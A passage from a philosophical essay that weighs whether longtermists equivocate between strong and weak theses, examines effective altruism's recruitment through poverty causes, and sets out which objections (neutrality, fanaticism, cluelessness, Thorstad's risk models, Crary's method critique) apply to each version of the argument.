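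His answer to Samuel about tiny probabilities was more questionable. He said he would not endorse longtermism if it relied on vanishingly small chances of enormous value, and pointed out that many researchers consider the risk from AI substantial. But in the 2021 paper, he and Greaves had tentatively accepted that even such gambles could be worth taking. The two positions are compatible, because the paper also argues that the probabilities are not that small for governments. Still, he did not mention in his answer that he had defended this style of reasoning in print, which would have mattered to anyone worried about it.

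To complete the motte-and-bailey, MacAskill would have to return to the strong thesis after his critics had gone. There is little sign of this, even in his bolder "Better Futures" essays. He and Greaves also never withdrew their paper, so he has held the strong thesis, with some doubt, all along. This fits Shackel's description poorly, because a motte-and-bailey involves leaving a position and then returning to it.

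Conduct is harder to judge because, if the weak and strong theses recommend the same actions for now, as MacAskill says, it is usually impossible to tell from a person's actions which thesis they rely on. Greaves acknowledged to Samuel that she feels awful when she walks past a homeless person, because she supports longtermist causes instead, but said she thinks this is right because those causes do more good. A weak longtermist who accepted the same estimates might give in the same way. Nor is it possible to tell which thesis lies behind the grants of the funds that dropped the word "longtermism".

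### One movement, several speakers

When Manheim attacked strong longtermism in 2021, Ord and MacAskill replied that it was not their view, while several other commenters said they did hold it. To an outsider, this kind of disagreement can look like a movement retreating to a weaker claim under criticism. If Anna defends the strong thesis in a journal and Ben, who has never accepted it, defends the weak one on the radio, neither has equivocated. Ben would be at fault if he used Anna's figures for the future population to argue for a larger budget and then disowned them when a listener objected.

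Scott Alexander's 2022 essay "Effective Altruism as a Tower of Assumptions" offers a general defence. The ground floor is the idea that we should help other people and try to do it well. Particular causes, such as AI safety, are on higher floors, and someone who rejects a higher floor can stay on a lower one. A person who thinks worrying about AI is absurd still has a reason to give money to fight malaria. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, similarly argues that reasonable people can disagree about how to put effective altruism into practice, but that everyone should share its basic goals.

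This is good advice for someone deciding what to do with her own money. It would become a motte-and-bailey if Alexander used the appeal of the ground floor to defend the upper floors.

Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, accepts the basic premise of effective altruism. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, a conversation with Torres published in the magazine, he describes himself as a "lowercase effective altruist" and says this is why he is a socialist. He objects that advocates make the movement sound too obvious to oppose and then lead people to conclusions that disturb them. At a party, he once heard an effective altruist tell a law student that it was wrong to take a job in legal aid. The effective altruist argued that someone else would do that job anyway, so she should join a Wall Street firm and give away her salary.

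*Buying good effective altruism and the moral marketplace*, a forum post by a critic, complains that the definition of "effective" is loose enough to justify almost any cause. If so, the ground floor gives little support to any particular room above it, and longtermists have to supply the missing premises themselves. Suppose they need ten, and each is 90% likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all ten are true is

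$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so someone can find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. Advocates who list their premises allow a listener to make this calculation. It is harder to make if they speak only of "doing good" from beginning to end.

The tower also suits individuals better than institutions. A donor can accept only the ground floor, but a fund has to spend her money on a particular cause and should tell her which cause that is.

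Torres makes a different complaint, that longtermism implies present suffering matters only insofar as relieving it improves the far future. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach expressed a related suspicion in the title of a 2022 essay, "Long-termism: An Ethical Trojan Horse", which implies that an attractive concern for future generations brings less attractive priorities in with it. Torres grants, however, that some longtermists give money to relieve global poverty and care about other present problems. These longtermists may reject the implication, or accept the theory without living by it, neither of which would be deception.

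Torres also says that longtermists spent years quietly seeking influence with governments and technology billionaires before MacAskill's publicity campaign of 2022. That is closer to a charge of concealment, although the arguments of Ord, Greaves and MacAskill were publicly available during those years.

### Public and inner effective altruism

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that effective altruism has had two versions since it began, one about global poverty for newcomers and the press, and one about AI and existential risk for committed members. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, observed the movement's online spaces for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and based her paper on 4,836 of them, about a quarter of which came from three community forums. She did not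 try to interview members, because she expected them to speak less candidly to a researcher than to each other.

On her account, the movement uses the same phrases for both audiences with different meanings.

| Phrase | Meaning for the public | Meaning for committed members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Expected-value calculations from subjective estimates |
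| The world's most pressing problems | Poverty and preventable disease | Unsafe AI, unsafe biotechnology and technological stagnation |
| The most effective charities | Those that GiveWell recommends | AI safety groups, policy institutes and projects that build the movement |

The two meanings of impartiality are compatible, and someone who accepts the first has some reason to accept the second. The change in what counts as evidence is more serious. Someone might join because trials had shown that bednets save lives, and later encounter an argument for AI safety that no such trial supports. Gleiberman calls the shared vocabulary a "credibility bridge", because it carries trust from uncontroversial claims to controversial ones.

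Gleiberman also rejects the popular story that effective altruists cared about poverty until billionaires led them towards the far future. Ord was already a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. In 2012, MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced" by the arguments about existential risk. Ten years later, while promoting his book, he said that the thought of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first. Both statements could be true, but the later one makes his interest sound newer than it was, because he had discussed existential risk as a cause for his organisations since about 2010.

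This history doesn't show that the concern for poverty was insincere. Beckstead presented himself to journalists as a campaigner against poverty while writing about existential risk, but he also gave to poverty charities. By 2022, effective altruists had spent far more on global health than on AI safety, which would be strange if poverty were only bait.

Gleiberman's categories also make her thesis hard to refute. She places people who join to fight poverty at the edge of the movement and identifies its core largely with AI and existential risk, so a member who cares mostly about malaria can look peripheral by definition. She acknowledges that some deeply involved members still put present-day causes first, and she does not doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good.

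### Were people recruited through poverty?

The best evidence of a deliberate bait-and-switch is a 2011 forum discussion, quoted by Gleiberman, about the organisation that became 80,000 Hours. Someone posting as "Utilitymonster", who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, recommended that it "[t]alk about lives saved with their public face" and let the most committed members hear about existential risk. The poster added that if an excellent opportunity arose later, the organisation could direct resources there. Gleiberman withholds the poster's identity but believes the claim to be a leader, partly because prominent members who took part in the forum never questioned it.

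Other influential people gave similar advice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that the public would immediately recognise only "sending money to Africa" as good. Alexander wrote the same year that even supporters of AI charities, himself included, should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of several effective altruist groups, said in 2018 that his fundraising organisation put the long-term future first but found it "much easier" to raise money for poverty charities. Donors to those charities may have got what they paid for, but they would have had a stronger complaint if the organisation had used their gifts to draw them towards causes it had not mentioned.

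The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that some introductory articles about poverty were written by people who gave only to an AI research institute, and urged effective altruists to name the cause they really thought best.

Members who came to longtermism through effective altruism disagree about whether anyone misled them. One joined because of GiveWell's recommended charities, took several years to accept longtermism, and "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to learn that the leading members cared most about the far future, but uneasy that their public materials gave a different impression. He compared the arrangement, with some exaggeration, to a conspiracy or a church. His complaint is more credible because he welcomed the focus on the far future. A former employee of an effective altruist organisation reported hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty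 was just a way to attract newcomers.

The movement's own 2017 survey reported that new members are typically attracted to poverty relief and later "branch out". It described poverty as the top of the "outreach funnel" and AI as nearer the bottom. But honest persuasion would produce the same pattern as deception, and departures could exaggerate it. Suppose 100 people join because of poverty, 60 of them leave, and 20 of the remaining 40 become longtermists. Half of the remaining members have changed their priorities, but only a fifth of the original recruits have. Gleiberman thinks that many people who resisted the focus on AI have drifted away since 2018. A better survey would record what recruits knew about longtermist causes when they joined and ask them years later whether they felt misled.

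Effective altruists have become more open about longtermist causes since about 2016. A 2019 guide for local organisers still said that poverty and animal welfare are easier to talk about, but warned that mentioning only those causes could mislead people and feel like a "bait and switch". *“Big tent” effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)* describes how Giving What We Can takes people who arrive through charitable giving and introduces them to the wider movement. It also describes offering donors a clear choice between helping people now and helping future generations. Donors who see both options at the start have little reason to feel deceived if they later change their minds.

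By 2022, Alexander himself wanted to open with AI's danger to people alive today. The charge that the movement hides its concern about AI behind poverty therefore fits some outreach from about 2011 to 2016 much better than the movement now.

Alexander's later approach also has a disclosure problem. He favoured talking about existential risk partly because it "forestalls attacks" about neglecting people who are suffering today. A recruit who joins to protect her family may find that her colleagues care mainly about people who do not exist yet. This is a milder fault than sending a malaria donor to work on AI, because the recruit knows what the work is. Alexander also said that philosophers who are really motivated by longtermism should say so, and he made this argument in public.

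### A binding promise in politics

If longtermists could commit to a modest policy, critics would have less reason to fear a return to the bold one. Shulman and Thornley propose that, in politics, longtermists commit to having governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever measures for the distant future their citizens are willing to pay for.

Shulman and Thornley anticipate a longtermist who accepts this policy only in public and only for now. She would privately lobby for measures that go further, and once governments had funded everything that passed the test, she would press for more. They reject both plans, arguing that longtermists should not urge governments to go beyond what citizens support, even in private.

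MacAskill's reasoning covers agreement only "on the current margin", which leaves open the worry of what strong longtermists will ask for when the margin moves. Shulman and Thornley answer this worry by asking strong longtermists to keep to the modest policy even where a strong longtermist policy would go further. They add that the bargain would save money that opposing lobbyists would otherwise spend cancelling out each other's efforts.

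Outsiders could check part of this promise by comparing longtermists' speeches, submissions to government and support for particular bills with what the test recommends. Shulman and Thornley want executive orders and statutes to apply their test to catastrophes, so that anyone could judge a programme without guessing at its supporters' motives. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required American agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down some regulations because agencies paid too little attention to the results. But the precedents for the proposal mostly concern regulations, while most of what Shulman and Thornley propose is public spending, which Congress can approve whether or not it passes a cost-benefit test.

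Private lobbying and the choice of numbers would be much harder to monitor. An advocate who claims that a programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, rather than 0.1, can justify five times the budget. A strong longtermist could obey the rule and still choose whichever estimate supports the budget she already wanted. This would be more difficult if independent forecasters fixed their estimates before anyone proposed a programme.

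The promise covers only politics, so a private foundation or an AI company could still act on the strong thesis. Shulman and Thornley also cannot make the promise for other longtermists, and they do not propose anyone to monitor it.

The most informative evidence would come from a case in which keeping the promise means giving up something longtermists want. Suppose Americans are willing to pay $1.65 billion a year for refuges and similar projects, and Congress considers spending $5 billion. A longtermist who keeps the promise cannot lobby for the other $3.35 billion, even in private and even if she believes it would protect trillions of future lives. If she publicly opposed the extra spending, critics would have good reason to believe her.

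## Which objections still apply to the weaker versions

A longtermist who gives up the strong thesis still has to defend whatever replaces it, and an old objection still applies if the replacement relies on the premise the critic attacked. The weak thesis and the present-generation argument each avoid some of the objections, though not the same ones, and remain open to others.

### Is it a loss if happy people never exist?

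Longtermists who want to prevent extinction for the sake of the future assume that the world is worse if happy people never come to exist. Philosophers who accept the "intuition of neutrality" deny this.

Plant (2023) brings this objection against the weak thesis in a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. He argues that the book's first premise, "Future people count", hides the disputed step. MacAskill supports the premise by comparing distance in time to distance in space. But a person on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, while almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because our choices affect whether they will live. It is much less clear that we can benefit or harm someone who may never exist. Plant acknowledges that MacAskill returns to the question late in the book, where he rejects neutrality and adopts something very close to the total view. But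 MacAskill defends that view in only about four pages, after telling readers that his premises are not particularly controversial.

A weak longtermist could set extinction aside and try to improve the lives of whoever lives in the future. Plant objects to this too, because our choices change who is born, as in Mogensen's example of Hiroko. If a policy causes Bob to be born instead of Angela, nobody's life has gone better, even if Bob is happier than Angela would have been. To call this an improvement, a longtermist must hold that the world is better with Bob in it than with Angela, although it is not better *for* Bob.

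That premise is more modest than the total view, so someone can accept it and still see no loss in an empty future. According to PhilPapers, longtermism can hold even if preventing extinction has no special value, because the best long-term outcome may be higher well-being for each person. Neutrality therefore does not refute the weak thesis, but it would shift longtermists' focus from preventing extinction to improving future lives.

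Neutrality also gives present people less protection than critics might hope. In the talk *Neutrality about creating good lives*, Steele (2022) discusses a problem known as "greedy neutrality". Suppose a policy makes everyone alive today much worse off but adds a trillion good lives later. If the added lives counted for nothing, the policy would make things worse. On some versions of neutrality, however, they can offset the harm, so the outcome is not worse overall. Steele concludes that the best way to resist longtermist demands is to challenge their empirical assumptions.

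The present-generation argument avoids this dispute because it counts only people who already exist.

Riedener, another contributor to the Oxford volume, argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism. But he also finds it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now, which is close to what weak longtermists say.

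One of Plant's objections is a bigger problem for the weak thesis than for the strong one. The weak thesis relies on the premises that future people matter, that there could be many of them, and that we can improve their lives. Plant objects that the same could be said of philosophers, or almost any other group, and it doesn't follow that helping them is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists can reply that the far future matters more than the alternatives, and they offer figures to support the comparison. Weak longtermists still have to explain what makes something a *key* priority, and Plant finds no such explanation in MacAskill's book.

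### Tiny chances of vast value

Critics who accuse longtermists of fanaticism object to the premise that a large enough benefit is worth pursuing however unlikely it is. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) examines how heavily longtermists rely on this premise. He compares projects for the near and far future in two models. In one, humanity settles space in every direction, so the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing.

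The case for longtermism holds up well if we maximise expected value and accept choices that depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. On some plausible views of the world, though, longtermist projects have higher expected value largely because of those probabilities. Tarsney concludes that the case may need either a tolerance for fanaticism, meaning a willingness to let such probabilities decide what we do, or empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

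*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving a billion years. If Beckstead is right, a vast future is not a remote possibility, though any one donor's chance of helping to bring it about may still be tiny.

Weak longtermists can avoid fanaticism by supporting only projects with a reasonable chance of success. If the risk of existential catastrophe this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, a government that removes a hundredth of that risk has a 1-in-600 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is too high for the policy to count as fanatical. Weak longtermists would lose this defence if they also justified projects with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success by citing 10<sup>24</sup> future people.

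For people who count only present lives, the possible benefit is limited to saving the 8 billion people alive today. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all is worth 0.008 lives, so they have no reason to make large sacrifices for it. Small probabilities can still be a problem for individual donors, as they are in Greaves and MacAskill's argument. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, someone who pays $10,000 of the cost buys a 1-in-40-billion chance of preventing it.

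Ignoring small probabilities can also lead people to let a preventable catastrophe happen. Suppose a catastrophe is certain unless people act, and each of ten million people can lower its probability by one in ten million for a dollar. If they all disregard chances below one in a million, nobody pays and the catastrophe happens. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, warns more generally that purely moral arguments against longtermism may prove too much, because they would imply that we should reject it even if we had far better opportunities to help future people.

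### Can anyone foresee the far future?

Longtermists also assume that we can tell which actions will make the far future better. Tarsney breaks this assumption into parts. Imagine a campaign to add protections for individual rights to a country's constitution. It greatly improves the far future only if four things are true:

- The protections make the country significantly better at any given time.
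- The campaign makes them significantly more likely.
- The protections last once the country has them.
- Without the campaign, the country would have gone without them for a similarly long time.

Plant doubts that MacAskill's main historical example, the abolition of slavery, meets the last condition. MacAskill suggests that slavery might still exist if the early abolitionists had not campaigned against it. Plant replies that, in other movements for rights, many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. He adds that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, which he considers a generous assumption, this would be a magnificent achievement but would not show that anyone can deliberately change the next million years.

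Research on forecasting is not very encouraging either. In Philip Tetlock's studies, the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance within five years, though Tarsney notes it remained significantly above chance. Tarsney knows of no comparable data on forecasts more than a century ahead.

The cluelessness objection is more serious, because it casts doubt on our ability to tell whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad overall. Greaves and MacAskill consider five precise versions of the objection and conclude that none defeats their argument. The easiest case to handle is when we have no reason to expect either good or bad side effects, because the two possibilities cancel out in expectation. It is harder to know what to do when we have plausible reasons to expect both.

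Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, deliberately constructs such a story. Suppose humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction each century for the next 10,000 years. Its chance of surviving them all is 13.3%. Now suppose that a nuclear war today would have a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but would frighten the survivors into lowering the later risk to 1.9% a century. The chance of survival becomes

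$$0.95 \times 0.981^{100} \approx 14.0\%$$

so the war seems to help. Schwitzgebel does not want anyone to start one. His point is that we cannot reliably judge which stories of this kind are true over a billion years, and that we tend to believe the ones that appeal to us.

Schwitzgebel has two further arguments that the effects of our actions wash out over such periods. One is that if there is any chance that the universe lasts forever and that each action has infinitely many good and bad effects, an action's expected value is undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson propose a way round this in the Oxford volume, but Schwitzgebel doubts that it fully succeeds.

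His other argument assumes only a finite future. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity nearly eliminates existential risk and secures good values within 10,000 years. After that, there is only a 1% chance every million years that something undoes our efforts. The probability that they still matter in a billion years is

$$0.01 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.0000004$$

or about 1 in 2 million, before we even consider whether any one person's action made the difference.

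Schwitzgebel objects to reasoning about the next billion years, but not to planning for the next thousand. He supports many of the measures longtermists recommend because he thinks they are probably good over a thousand years. In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), Chappell reports that Schwitzgebel already accepted much of Ord's practical advice. Chappell found Schwitzgebel's objections at the time interesting but unpersuasive.

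A horizon of a thousand years would suit many weak longtermists, but it would greatly reduce the figures behind the strong thesis. With ten billion people in each century, the next thousand years would contain 10<sup>11</sup> people. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety would then save a million expected lives, which is four times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets, rather than 4,000 times as many. The weak thesis does not require the larger advantage. But MacAskill subtitled his book "A million-year view", and a weak longtermist who plans a million years ahead faces the same difficulty as a strong one.

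Shulman and Thornley need to predict only about ten years ahead, which is easier, but Tetlock's results are a reason for caution even over a decade. Safety work can also backfire in the short term. For example, research on deflecting asteroids might give someone the means to direct one towards Earth.

### Thorstad's argument about persistent risk

Longtermists often cite high estimates of existential risk as a reason to spend more on reducing it. Thorstad, an editor of the Oxford volume, argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk can make reducing it less valuable. He accepts the total view and the use of expected value for the sake of argument.

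Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The probability of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\dots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a 20% risk, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive, it gains *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore

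$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk *r* cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. Even eliminating this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century.

Measuring the reduction in percentage points makes matters worse for someone who believes the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%. If the risk is 20% every century and each century contains ten billion people, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for AI safety, which lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, saves

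$$\frac{10^{-5}}{0.2}\times 10^{10} = 500{,}000$$

expected lives, only twice as many as bednets.

Thorstad tests more optimistic assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. If centuries don't become more valuable, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 0.56 times the present century's value.

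A longtermist who puts existential risk at 20% this century can claim that reducing it has astronomical value only if the risk will soon fall sharply. Thorstad calls this prediction the "time of perils" hypothesis. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20% for some centuries and then drops permanently.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
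|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

#### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none of them convincing. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but does not explain in detail how this would reduce the risk enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and further consumption benefits them less. In his model, however, the danger comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. The third reason is that humanity may settle other planets, which would protect it against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence or a pathogen that travellers carry with them.

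Thorstad leaves aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every risk. This is a significant gap because many longtermists now work mainly on AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the risk might be low even if it is constant. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that a common estimate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high.

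A longtermist can also reply that she doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose it is 20% this century, and there is a 1% chance that it then drops permanently to one in a million per century. In that case, surviving this century would be worth a million centuries. Cutting the present risk by a fraction *f* is then worth at least

$$f \times 0.2 \times 0.01 \times 10^{6}\,v = 2{,}000\,fv$$

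This is a strong reply, because it is hard to be 99% sure that no such drop will happen. But under this reply, nearly all of the value comes from an unlikely future, so the longtermist is again relying on a small probability of a vast benefit.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors pushes the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates. In *The scope of longtermism*, he says that longtermism probably holds for a philanthropist who can fund any cause, but that it applies to far fewer decisions than its supporters suggest.

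#### Do the weaker arguments need the risk to fall?

A weak longtermist can accept Thorstad's models, because securing an extra century of human life is valuable enough to be one important priority among others. If she does, she can no longer support her view by citing quadrillions of future people.

The present-generation argument doesn't need the risk to fall in later centuries. People alive now gain nothing from a safer world in the year 3000, but they do gain from a lower chance of being killed by a catastrophe. If that chance is 20%, cutting it by a hundredth, to 19.8%, saves an expected 16 million of the 8 billion people alive today. If it is 2%, the same proportional cut saves 1.6 million. A higher risk therefore strengthens the present-generation argument, although it does not raise the value of the same cut in Thorstad's basic model.

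Thorstad acknowledges that his models give little reason to doubt projects that are worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert (*#18 David Thorstad*), he credited effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19, and distinguished whether a project does good from whether it is the *best* use of the money. He also said he doesn't think existential risk is very high. If he is right, the present-generation argument is weaker, but that objection is part of the dispute over risk estimates.

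### Crary's objection to the method

Crary rejects as politically blind the premise that adding up well-being from a detached standpoint shows what does the most good. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that recognising an injustice requires understanding its history and how it continues, and that unjust systems often persist partly because they hide their victims' suffering.

A weaker thesis does not answer this objection, because it changes how much weight the future gets but not how longtermists compare outcomes. Crary considers Peter Singer's weaker version. Singer doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment, and thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the future. Crary replies that his version still fails to account for unjust structures because it keeps effective altruism's method.

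Crary's main example is climate change. She says Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, but not the new values and substantial social change that she thinks are necessary. MacAskill does say that he wants "systemic change" and that companies like Shell need to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective non-profits. But his statement shows that a longtermist can recognise a political cause of harm.

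Defenders answer that their method can take politics into account. Crary reports that Jeff Sebo and Singer see nothing in principle that prevents effective altruists from evaluating social movements or using qualitative evidence from sociology and political theory. Chappell's distinction between effective altruism's goals and its practice supports a similar reply, that an effective altruist should support a mass movement if it would do more good than a research institute.

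Crary rejects this answer because she thinks the detached standpoint itself prevents people from seeing injustice, but she does not show that it must. Someone comparing vaccine research with a campaign to change patent law, for example, needs to know who opposes the change and why, and can find this out before estimating the campaign's chances.

Longtermism's defenders show that longtermists could take political causes seriously, but not that they do. Longtermists also have less excuse than malaria charities for ignoring what is hard to measure. Greaves and MacAskill recommend AI safety without hard quantitative evidence, so they cannot dismiss a political movement merely because its effects are uncertain.

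Crary's complaint about the method applies at least as strongly to the present-generation argument. The values of life that Shulman and Thornley use depend on how income is now distributed. Using the figures in their exchange with Ord, a government would value an American life several times as highly as a British one. Most of the money in their package would also go to technical measures against pandemics. The charge of neglecting the present has less force against Shulman and Thornley, because they do care about people suffering today.

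### Which argument uses which premise

The table gives the premise behind each objection and the extent to which each argument relies on it.

| Premise under attack | Strong longtermism | Weak longtermism | Present-generation argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is worse if happy people never exist | Yes, when the aim is to prevent extinction for the sake of future people | Only when it gives priority to preventing extinction for their sake | No |
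| A large enough benefit makes up for any small probability | Yes, unless the chance of success is substantial | No, if it supports only projects with a reasonable chance of success | No, because the benefit cannot exceed the lives of people now alive |
| We can predict which actions improve the far future | Yes, usually over many thousands of years | Yes, but a few centuries may be enough | No, but it needs predictions over about ten years |
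| Existential risk is already low or will fall sharply | Yes, if reducing the risk is to have astronomical value | No, but its case is weaker without this premise | No |
| Adding up well-being from a detached standpoint shows what does the most good | Yes | Yes, when its supporters rank causes this way | Yes, in the form of cost-benefit analysis |
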